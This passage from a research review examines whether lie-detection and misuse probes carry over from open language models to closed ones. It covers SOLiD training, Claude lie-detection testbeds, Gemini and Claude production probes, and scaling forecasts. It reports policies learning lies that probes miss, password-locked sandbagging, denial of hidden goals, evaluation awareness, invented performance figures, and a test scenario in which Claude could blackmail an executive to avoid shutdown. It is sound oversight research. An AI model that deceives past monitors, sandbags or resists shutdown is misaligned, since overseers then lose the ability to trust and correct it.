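If the probe catches a share *t* of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*. This is less than the reward of 1 for a truthful response whenever *t* is above one third. A policy that couldn't tell which lies the probe misses would therefore do better by being honest, even against a poor probe.

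*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the experiments, reports that policies lied in more than 85% of responses when the probe caught 60–70% of lies, and in less than 25% when it caught over 80%. The lies almost always got past the probe used in training. The rate of lying also depended on the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, the share of deceptive responses ranged from 25% under a strong penalty to 95% with none.

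### Why larger models could have done worse

Cundy and Gleave trained policies at 1B, 3B and 8B and saw no clear trend with size. Their probes' AUROC rose from 0.981 at 1B to 0.995 at 70B, which should help larger models. But a larger reward model also needs fewer examples to learn patterns in the data, including labellers' preference for lies the probe misses.

The number of missed lies that the reward model can learn from depends heavily on the probe's true positive rate. In a dataset of 55,000 pairs, a probe that catches 60% of lies misses 22,000, while one that catches 99% misses 550. A small reward model might not learn anything useful from 550 examples, but a frontier-scale one might. To imitate a stronger reward model, Cundy and Gleave trained one on the exact rewards instead of the noisy comparisons. Policies trained with it generally lied more at a given true positive rate.

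### The trend across model sizes

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) ran the whole procedure on five Llama-3 models from 1B to 405B and six Qwen-3 models from 0.6B to 32B. They adjusted the penalty during training so that policies of every size drifted about equally far from their starting points.

The main measure is undetected deception, the share of a policy's responses that are deceptive but the probe doesn't flag. GPT-4o judged which responses were deceptive. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% at 1B to 14% at 405B.

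A rate of 14% is compatible with a probe that catches 99% of lies, because the 99% applies to lies in the labelled dataset. The policy writes its own responses, and training favours the lies that the probe misses. Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured every policy with the probe's threshold at a score of 0.999, whatever threshold they had used for labelling. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the probe caught only about 80% of the dataset's lies at that threshold.

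They checked the trend with a Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which measures whether values tend to fall in order from the smallest model to the largest. For Llama, the decline is clear when the probe catches at least 80% of lies, even without the 405B model (p ≤ 0.003). At lower detection rates, it is marginally significant (p = 0.041) and depends on the 405B result. For Qwen, the decline is clear at detection rates of 90% and 99% (p < 0.001) but not significant at 70% or below.

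The 405B result is the least certain because Hollinsworth and colleagues ran each setting only once at that size, compared with three times for the other Llama models. With 200 test prompts, the 14% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points from sampling alone, and a second training run might have differed by more. The test also establishes only the direction of the trend, so it can't be used to calculate the rate in a larger model.

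### More honest starting models

Better probes can't directly explain much of this decline, because the experimenters fixed the true positive rate. At a given setting, the probe misses about the same share of lies in the labelled data at every model size. A more accurate probe flags fewer honest responses, but this mainly saves the trusted labeller's time, because SOLiD gives an honest response a reward of 1 whether or not the probe flags it. Greater accuracy could still reduce undetected deception if the lies the probe misses are harder to learn from, or if it flags more of the policy's lies at the 0.999 threshold.

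The larger models were also more honest before any of this training. The smallest models gave deceptive responses about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Some of the small models' deception was probably confusion, since they often made up details and the judge counted claims unsupported by the context as deceptive.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of two factors on a policy's undetected deception. The first was the starting model's rate of undetected deception, measured after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. The second was how often the reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest response. They put both factors on the same scale and repeated the regression for 14 sets of experiments.

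Both influences had positive coefficients in all 14 sets. The two coefficients differed significantly in two sets, where the reward model mattered more. As the experimenters had feared, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly when the probe caught 80% of lies or fewer. They conclude that the larger models' more honest starting points compensated for this.

The paper calls this evidence suggestive, since model size could affect both influences and the outcome. Some sets also had very few runs, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the influences are equally strong. If the explanation is right, a frontier model that starts out less honest than Llama-3 405B could end up telling more undetected lies, even with an equally accurate probe.

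### The cost of a mismatched probe

These results come from probes trained on the same kind of data as the policy. A developer may have no labelled lies for a new task, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained probes on two other datasets and tested those probes on DolusChat. MASK has about 1,000 examples in which the prompt pressures the model to lie. TrueFalseFacts has 612 simple statements, half of them false. Hollinsworth and colleagues give the following false positive rates in a summary of the paper, with each probe set to catch 90% of lies.

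| Series | Probe's training data | Honest responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | DolusChat | 0.3% |
| Llama-3 | MASK | 3.7% |
| Llama-3 | TrueFalseFacts | 14% |
| Qwen-3 | DolusChat | 1.9% |
| Qwen-3 | MASK | 43–67% |

The mismatched probes produced policies with about as little undetected deception as the matched ones. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the experimenters set each probe's threshold to catch the same share of DolusChat's lies. Setting thresholds this way requires labelled lies from the new task, which a developer using a mismatched probe may not have.

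To illustrate the effect of the false positives, suppose a developer has a million responses, 5% of them lies, and a probe that catches 90% of the lies.

| False positive rate | Responses sent to the trusted labeller | Share of lies caught by checking as many responses at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 47,850 | 5% |
| 14% | 178,000 | 18% |
| 67% | 681,500 | 68% |

With the matched Llama probe, the trusted labeller reads about 5% of the responses, which include 90% of the lies. At a false positive rate of 67%, the labeller reads more than two thirds of the responses, and picking responses at random would work nearly as well.

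The experimenters attribute Llama's better transfer to the model series, and within Llama the effect of size depended on the kind of mismatch, so the better transfer doesn't show that the gap narrows with size. In one set of tests, they replaced DolusChat's responses, which other companies' frontier models had written, with on-policy responses written by the studied model. At high true positive rates, a probe trained on the original responses flagged more than half of the 8B model's own honest responses. Training the probe on the model's own text largely solved this at 70B, where false positives stayed low up to a true positive rate of 90%. But when a probe trained on the model's own text judged the original responses, false positives rose much more at 70B than at 8B. As in Kumar's tests with pirate talk and other styles, a larger model didn't make the probe reliably more robust.

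### Removing the trusted labeller

A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, needs trusted labels only to train the probe because it rejects every flagged response without review. But an honest response that the probe wrongly flags now gets a reward of −1. With matched data and a probe that caught at least 90% of lies, the undetected deception rate was about 10–20%, similar to the standard method's.

False positives should matter more here because they penalise honesty. Cundy and Gleave saw one policy lie much more often at a true positive rate of 95% and suggested false positives as a possible cause. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this problem even in a harsher test, where a MASK probe flagged about half of the honest responses on Llama 8B. They suggest that the clearest honest responses may still have received higher rewards than ambiguous ones, but they did not test this. In their summary,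 they still warn that a high false positive rate could make SOLiD-Defer worse than the standard method.

### What the probe detects after training

Most of the on-policy lies came from adding an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response" to the system prompt. Others came without such an instruction, and the probes did much worse on these. The table shows how often a probe scored a lie above the honest response to the same prompt.

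| Model | Probe's training text | Lies without an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Model's own | 0.61 |
| Llama 8B | Pre-written | 0.54 |
| Llama 70B | Model's own | 0.72 |
| Llama 70B | Pre-written | 0.53 |

The figure for instructed lies was between 0.90 and 1.00. At the threshold used, the probe flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies at 8 billion parameters and 2% at 70 billion.

Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the uninstructed lies were subtle and some barely count as lies. In one, the assistant admits, in nearly the same words as the honest response, that explosives had passed through its checkpoint. But the policies trained under SOLiD also tended to mislead through omission and euphemism, so a probe that misses subtle lies would miss many of the lies this training encourages.

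A policy could also learn to lie in a way that changes its activations and hides the lie from the probe. SOLiD reduces this risk by using the probe only for labelling, so the policy never receives the probe's score directly. The experimenters also ran the probe on the original model's activations when they measured the policies. When they retrained the probe on the policy's own activations at 8B and 70B, undetected deception stayed the same within error. The lies therefore don't seem to have become harder or easier to detect from the trained policy's activations.

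Results from other kinds of training are less reassuring. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as a software test, decides the reward. After this training, probes had a mean AUROC of only 0.376 outside their original domain, although nobody had optimised the models against the probes. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) adds that a probe refitted on the task's own domain could still separate honest code from code that cheated the check. This kind of training is becoming more important, but Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test SOLiD with it. They also did not test reasoning models or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

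The lies in DolusChat are also easier to find than the lies probes would be most useful for catching. Each one conflicts with facts in the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text can spot it. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that such monitors would outperform probes here, and they want to test probes on lies where the text doesn't contain the relevant information. The lies that Cooney and colleagues trained models to tell about hidden goals are closer to that case, and probes did much worse on them. SOLiD also depends on someone being able to recognise lies, because its probe learns from trusted labels.

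## Evidence from closed models and the largest open ones

Developers can run the same probes on their closed models that outsiders run on open ones, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published some results. Anthropic's lie-detection probes did much worse on a Claude model than the same method had done on Llama-3.3-70B. But probes for dangerous requests work well enough that both companies run them on real traffic. Dangerous requests are easier to detect because a person can usually label them by reading the conversation.

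### Lie detection in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared lie detectors on five testbeds built from Anthropic's own models.

| Testbed | Model | False or misleading behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Picks wrong answers when the user states a harmful purpose |
| MASK | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | States falsehoods to fit a role set by the system prompt |
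| Password Lock | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fine-tuned | Gets maths problems wrong unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fine-tuned | Obeys an encrypted instruction but denies knowing about it |
| Auditing game | Claude 3.5 Haiku, fine-tuned | Exploits flaws in reward models but denies having this goal |

No detector was allowed to train on labelled lies from the testbeds, since an overseer wouldn't have any. The simplest method was to show the model a transcript of its own answer and ask it to score the chance that the answer contained an inaccurate statement. This gave an average AUROC of 0.82 across the testbeds. Fine-tuning the model on examples of honest confessions and prompting it to be honest raised the average to 0.88.

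For the probes, Wang and colleagues followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, which trains on contrasting instructions, and tested them on roleplay scenarios.

| Model | Probe | AUROC on roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported | Average score over the answer | 0.964 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Average score over the answer, middle layer | 0.696 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Last token only, best layer and regularisation | 0.816 |

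The probes also transferred poorly to the auditing-game model's denials, and asking "Did you lie?" before probing didn't help overall. Wang and colleagues then stopped working on probes. The 0.816 and the 0.82 for self-classification aren't comparable because they come from different tests.

Haiku's limited capability could explain the poor result. It was the smaller, cheaper model of its generation, and Wang and colleagues say the auditing-game detectors often wrongly flagged ordinary answers because Haiku was less capable. But Cooney and colleagues' version of this probe did fairly well even on Gemma 4 E2B, one of their smallest models.

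Anthropic's training could also be responsible. Ying and colleagues found that post-training made truth probes transfer less well to sycophantic lies in Llama. Only Anthropic could check this, by running the probes on Haiku as it was before post-training.

The test may also have put Haiku at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues describe the roleplay transcripts as off-policy, meaning that the studied model did not write them. In the forum study that used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' roleplay data, Llama-3.3-70B had written the answers. If Wang and colleagues used the same text, Llama was processing its own answers while Haiku was processing another model's. In the SOLiD experiments, this kind of mismatch sharply increased false positives. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because results were also disappointing on the MASK lies, which were on-policy.

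At least some of what Haiku misreported was easy to read from its activations. In a version of Harm Pressure built with Haiku, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, called features, without using labels. They found one feature that represents the correct multiple-choice answer. A detector based on this feature alone was perfectly accurate, but it is useful only for multiple-choice questions, and someone had to find the feature first.

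These experiments can't separate the effects of capability, training and test design, but they show that a method with an AUROC of 0.96 on one open 70B model may do much worse on a closed one without adjustment. Wang and colleagues caution that probes might do better with dedicated development. They also tested a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about today's frontier models.

### Production probes for harmful requests

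*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores each exchange while Claude is writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

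This is the CC++ probe that Wu and Wei used on open models. During training, it averages its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens. With *z* as the averaged score at a position, the loss gives that position a weight of

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*).

If three positions score −3, −3 and 3, their weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and this weighting avoids penalising the probe for scoring the harmless part as harmless.

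Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of the probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get around the safeguards. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions. The text classifiers shared more errors with each other than with the probe, so activations seem to add some information.

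They then ran the full system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in every 110 exchanges the probe sent on. The probe works here as a filter that takes little compute, but overseers who want to use a truth probe on its own would need far greater precision.

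In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts and some multi-turn conversations. They then tested the probes on prompts that hid an attack request among up to a million tokens of ordinary code, and on requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

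| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed in rewritten requests | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error averages several kinds of mistake and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

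The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores over every token. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 5 and each of the other 899,900 tokens scores −1. The average is −0.9993, almost the same as a harmless prompt's −1. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens scores 5. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still averages over the whole prompt, so a long context can dilute its signal too.

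Google has since deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues found that the probes work best when combined with a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about, the error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

Kramár and colleagues also tested their probe designs on the open model Gemma-2 9B, using 12 public datasets. These tests produced the paper's only results on truth. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.94 and ordinary logistic regression had 0.93. The attention probe also had the highest median AUROC across the public datasets, yet on the closed model Gemini it missed most of the attacks in long prompts. The main reason was probably that prompt length changed between training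 and testing on Gemini, whereas the public test data resembled the training data.

The production results show that simple probes can detect at least one safety-relevant property in closed models from two developers. But in Wu and Wei's results, probe error fell faster with model size for harm than for truth. Developers can also generate labels for harmful requests easily, because a language model can recognise such requests from the text. Neither advantage applies to detecting false answers that nobody can check.

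Outsiders can verify only parts of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and FAR.AI attacked versions of Anthropic's system. Those attacks tested the system's overall robustness but not the probe's accuracy. Outsiders can repeat the Gemma-2 experiments but not the Gemini ones.

### Unspoken judgements in Claude models

Anthropic's interpretability researchers have also looked for beliefs and intentions that don't appear in Claude models' outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that translates an activation into a list of words without needing labeled data.

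1. For a layer ℓ, measure how a small change in the residual stream there would change it at the final layer, at the same token and later ones.
2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix, **J**ℓ.
3. Multiply a new activation by **J**ℓ, then apply the model's usual final step for turning activations into word scores.

The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say at some point, though they may not appear in its answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a prompt asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the lens before Claude answers "8". When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", so it was using the representation.

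The researchers applied the lens to three safety problems. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Before it wrote anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". The model normally never attempts blackmail in this test, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed such patterns. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed "manipulation" while the model was writing invented performance figures. In a model Anthropic had trained to sabotage code, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared even on ordinary coding requests.

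These findings are more direct evidence about hidden beliefs than a probe for harmful requests provides, and the blackmail experiment also suggests that the beliefs affect behaviour. But an overseer can't learn from a striking example how often the lens would miss a lie or show suspicious words during honest work. The overseer would also have to interpret the words. "Realistic" appeared when Opus 4.6 decided to edit the performance figures, and Anthropic thinks this probably meant that the model was trying to make its fake data look plausible. Someone who didn't know about the edit might have read the word differently.

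Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. It also detects what a model is disposed to say, so it might miss a belief that training has made the model unlikely to mention in any context.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, contain related findings about evaluation awareness. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic says the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed representations of evaluation awareness and reran its behavioural tests. The suppression led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to the card as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review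 by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

These results show that a representation found in small models also exists in much more capable ones, and that suppressing it changes those models' behavior. They don't extend the disputed scaling trend for evaluation awareness in open models, because they don't measure the same quantity at several sizes.

Anthropic also uses internal signals during training. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that checked training transcripts for sparse autoencoder features linked to deception, cheating on tasks and evaluation awareness. Such features can also respond to things their labels don't cover. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic discusses the model's internal conflation of roleplay with deception. A detector that depends on such a representation could flag harmless fiction as lying.

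Outsiders can test the lens, but not the findings about Claude. Anthropic released the lens's code and worked with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia on a demonstration with open-weight models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary based on several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. The company's report was still changing at the time, partly in response to the two commentators' questions, but these exchanges were not an independent replication.

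### An introspection test on Llama-3.1-405B

Findings can also fail to transfer from closed models to open ones. In a 2026 study, Lindsey tested whether Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. He added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. To pass, the model had to report an injection, name the concept, do so before its own text could reveal the concept, and remain coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Models without post-training didn't pass reliably.

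An independent researcher then repeated the test on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The main experiment ran 20 trials for each combination of two of Lindsey's concepts (love and capital letters), five injection strengths and two versions of the prompt, for a total of 400 trials, all at layer 84 of 126. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. Llama never passed, and 80 trials without an injection produced no false reports of detecting a thought. Three other layers and more finely spaced strengths gave the same result.

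Llama named the injected concept only when the injection was strong enough to turn its text into nonsense. Weak injections left the text coherent. If one of the 20 combinations had been as favourable as the best setting for Claude, with a 20% pass rate, the chance of 20 failures in a row would have been 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though the experiment may have missed the right setting.

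The researcher tentatively concludes that Anthropic's post-training, probably the part that shapes Claude's character, produces the ability. The experiment counts against the idea that any post-trained model with hundreds of billions of parameters will pass easily. But Llama-3.1-405B is less capable than Claude Opus 4, whose size Anthropic has not published, so capability could also explain the difference.

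The test also differed technically, because the researcher used different injection software and could afford to run Llama only with its weights compressed to 8 bits, which may disturb the activations. Two concepts are also a small sample. Lederman and Mahowald ran similar tests on other large open models and found that these models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. Llama may therefore have represented more about the injection than it could report, and probing its later layers could show whether it did.

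### What each level of access allows

Outsiders can test different claims about a closed model depending on what its developer lets them see or change.

| Access | What an outsider can do | What the outsider still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Ask the model to judge its own answers, or give its transcripts to another model | Detect knowledge that never affects the text |
| Token probabilities | Measure how close the model came to giving a different answer | Detect knowledge that doesn't affect those probabilities |
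| Scores from the developer's probes | Test the probes on new data | Choose another layer, train a better probe or check the code |
| Activations | Train new probes and compare them across models | Test whether the model uses a direction |
| Activations, with permission to edit them | Add or remove a direction and observe the effect | Separate the effects of training stages without earlier versions of the model |

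An outsider who can't see token probabilities can still estimate the chance that a model answers "yes" by asking the same question many times. With 100 answers, the estimate has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Direct access matters more when the probability is very small. If a model's chance of confessing rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand after a lie, an outsider would need a huge number of samples to notice.

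An outside group could test a developer's probe without seeing the model's activations. The group would write a set of true and false claims, keep the labels secret and send only the text. The developer would return the probe's scores, and the group would calculate the AUROC. Keeping the labels secret would prevent the developer from tuning the probe to the test. But if the probe failed, the group couldn't tell whether the model lacked the information or the developer had chosen a bad layer.

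In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could run the Claude 3.5 Haiku tests on current models, but they would need access to activations and permission to run their own code, not just access to transcripts and staff.

### How close the largest open models come

Open models now cover much of the size gap between small models and closed frontier models. FAR.AI ran SOLiD at 405 billion parameters, Cooney and colleagues tested models of up to 1 trillion, and the FIBS probes still detected censored falsehoods in Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. These results are evidence against the claim that probes stop working somewhere above 70 billion parameters. Nobody outside the companies that develop closed models knows how much of the size gap remains.

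The largest open models resemble closed models less in training than in size. A probe that had worked on Llama did badly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Llama-3.1-405B failed a test that Claude models sometimes pass. Neither comparison isolates the cause, but both are reasons not to treat an open model as a substitute for a closed one merely because it is large. Testing large open models from several developers is more informative than testing one, because it shows how much results vary when the training differs.

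Running the largest open models is expensive but possible for a small group. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of Llama-3.1-405B take up about 405 gigabytes. The independent researcher fitted them onto a rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. At the usual 16 bits, the weights take up 810 gigabytes and would not fit. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs two such machines even at 8 bits. At an assumed price of $3 per processor per hour, running at 8 bits costs $24 an hour for the 405B model and $48 for the larger one. By comparison, Pythia 6.9B needs about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and runs on a single processor.

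Activations also take up space. Each layer of Llama-3.1-405B produces 16,384 numbers per token, or about 33 kilobytes at 16 bits. Saving the last token's activations for a million statements takes about 33 gigabytes for one layer and 4.1 terabytes for all 126. A researcher who can't store that much has to choose a layer in advance or use fewer examples, and both choices have distorted results on smaller models.

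The cost also limits how often researchers can repeat an experiment. The SOLiD results at 405B, for example, come from single runs. Results from the largest open models therefore tend to be less certain than those from small ones, even though they are the most relevant to closed models.

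## Forecasting a closed model from an open series

An outsider who can't run a probe on a closed model can still try to forecast how well the probe would work. The forecast takes five steps.

1. Choose a quantity to measure, such as probe error on statements of fact.
2. Choose a horizontal axis, usually parameter count or a capability score.
3. Fit a curve to the open models in a series.
4. Predict the result for a larger open model that played no part in the fit, and check the prediction.
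5. Extend the curve to the closed model.

Outsiders can check the first four steps, but the last one assumes that the closed model lies on the same curve as the open ones. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem. Researchers study a few models, each with its own architecture, initial weights and training data, and draw conclusions about a wider population that they rarely define. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, points out that most work covers one type of network and doesn't separate findings about a particular model from general ones.

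### From 72 billion parameters to 1 trillion

Suppose a closed model has 1 trillion parameters. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 72 billion parameters and a truth-probe error of 0.056, so the closed model is log₂(1,000/72), or about 3.8, doublings larger. Each doubling in the Qwen2.5 series multiplies the error by 0.86. At that rate, the forecast error for the closed model is 0.056 × 0.86^3.8 ≈ 0.032.

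The table repeats this calculation with the rates Wu and Wei measured in their other series. It also shows where each series' own fitted line would be at 1 trillion parameters.

| Series | Error multiplier per doubling | Forecast starting from 0.056 at 72B | Forecast on the series' own line | Doublings from its largest probed model to 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 6.8 |
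| Gemma-4 | 0.79 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 3.8 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.89 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.93 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 6.2 |

The choice of series changes the forecast by a factor of two when all the forecasts share a starting point, and by a factor of more than six when each forecast follows its series' own line. However, the highest and lowest forecasts in the second case also extrapolate the furthest. An outsider doesn't know which of these series, if any, the closed model resembles.

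The closed model's size is also a guess. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates size from the share of obscure facts that a model can recall, because every stored fact takes up some of the model's capacity. Li calibrated the method on 93 open models, and the 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. For models that often refuse to answer, the estimate is only a lower bound.

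A threefold error in the closed model's estimated size changes the forecast less than the choice of open series does. At Qwen2.5's rate, such an error moves the forecast from 0.032 to between 0.025 and 0.040. With the same starting point for each series, allowing for uncertainty in both size and series gives a range of 0.013 to 0.048.

### How far a fitted line can reach

The forecast would be uncertain even if the closed model were just a larger Qwen2.5. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the slope has a larger effect the further a forecast goes beyond the data. The slope for Qwen2.5 has a standard error of 0.02. Together with the scatter of the seven models around the line, this gives a 95% prediction interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.05 at 1 trillion parameters, assuming the power law continues to hold.

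Wu and Wei's intervals for the slope are narrower, from 0.205 to 0.225, because they reflect only the variation between three repeats of the probe's training. The language model itself was trained only once at each size. Trott compared nine Pythia training runs at each of four sizes and found that attention heads focused on the previous token appeared at about the same point in training in every run, but their position in the network varied much more. Without repeating the language model's training, nobody can tell how much probe error would vary between runs.

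The best evidence for a long extrapolation comes from a test in Wu and Wei's appendix. They fitted the size law to the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models and predicted the error at 72B. That is 4.6 doublings beyond 3B, a longer jump than from 72B to 1 trillion parameters. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error for 8 of the 11 combinations of probe and task, while assuming no change from 3B was that accurate for only 2. A power law can therefore extrapolate this far within one series. But a margin of 0.02 around a forecast of 0.032 runs from 0.012 to 0.052, which covers nearly every forecast in the table.

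Research on benchmark scores also supports moderate extrapolation. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports an average error below 3 percentage points when predicting the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the training compute. A model with 1 trillion parameters is about 14 times the size of a 72B model, and its developer probably trained it on more text.

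A forecast that extends far beyond the fitted models depends mainly on whether the error has a floor. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), laws fitted to language models of 4 to 34 million parameters extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, estimates from different samples of training runs diverged because each implied a different floor.

Wu and Wei's best fits put the floor at or near zero, but for prompt injection, one of their two formulas with a floor allows values up to 0.033. The size law without a floor gives an error of 0.041 at 72B parameters and 0.025 at 1 trillion, so a floor of 0.033 would eliminate about half of the predicted improvement.

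A scaling law that fits well in one laboratory may not hold in another. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) compares two research groups that trained models on the same corpus and tested them on the same benchmarks, but found very different trends. The paper recommends that each investigator check for a scaling law with plots and regression diagnostics instead of assuming a published one applies.

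### Parameters or capability on the horizontal axis

Probe error follows a simple curve when plotted against parameter count. However, closed models' parameter counts are secret, and models of the same size can have different probe errors in different generations. The 4B model in the older Qwen1.5 series has a last-token probe error of about 0.14, while the line for Qwen3.5 gives about 0.08 at that size.

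Li found that newer models did not recall obscure facts measurably better than older models of the same size. If that also holds for these two Qwen series, the lower probe error suggests that newer training makes facts easier to read from the activations, not that the model stores more of them. But the two studies tested different facts, and Qwen1.5 may have stored fewer facts than other models of its size.

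Anyone with access to a closed model can test it to get a capability score. Cooney and colleagues summarised their lie detector results as rank correlations with such a score. A rank correlation depends only on how the models are ordered on each measure. If four models of increasing capability have detector accuracies of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the rank correlation is 1. It is also 1 if the accuracies are 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. The next model's accuracy would be 1.00 if the first pattern continued and 0.84 if the second did, so the correlation alone isn't enough to forecast it.

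The individual results vary too much for a precise forecast. Kimi K2.6 had the highest capability score of the 31 models, 54, but the contrastive probe's balanced accuracy on it was 0.84 and the Did-You-Lie probe's was 0.73. Both probes did better on Qwen3.5 27B, which scored 42. Even among the four models that scored 42, the contrastive probe's accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.95.

A least-squares line through all 31 results for the contrastive probe rises by about 0.003 in balanced accuracy for each point on the capability index. For a closed model that scored 60 on that index, the line predicts a balanced accuracy of 0.92, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.78 to above the maximum possible value of 1. The interval is so wide that the probe could be anything from a mediocre detector to a perfect one on that model.

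A single score may also combine abilities that affect probes differently. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates four underlying abilities from many benchmarks. Its 95% prediction intervals contained nearly all the benchmark scores of held-out models, including Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B. Most of the intervals' width came from real variation between models, so more data of the same kind would not narrow them much. The fit included smaller models from the same series as the held-out models, and a closed model may have no such smaller models.

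Recall of obscure facts could be a better axis than parameter count for forecasting how well truth probes work. Researchers can measure recall in a closed model by asking it ordinary questions, so they wouldn't have to rely on an uncertain parameter count. They would need to plot probe error against recall in several open series. If the series fell on one curve, the choice of series would matter less. This approach would help less with lies about the model's own goals, which have no obvious connection to how many facts it can recall.

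### What else differs in the closed model

The worked forecast used dense base models, which apply all their parameters to every token. A closed model may be a mixture-of-experts model, and an outsider must then decide whether to plot its total parameters or only those active for each token on the horizontal axis. Wu and Wei used last-token probes to compare two such models with the lines for dense models in the same series.

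| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Error on the dense line at the total | Error on the dense line at the active count | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 34.7B | 3B | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 25.8B | 4B | 0.056 | 0.131 | 0.071 |

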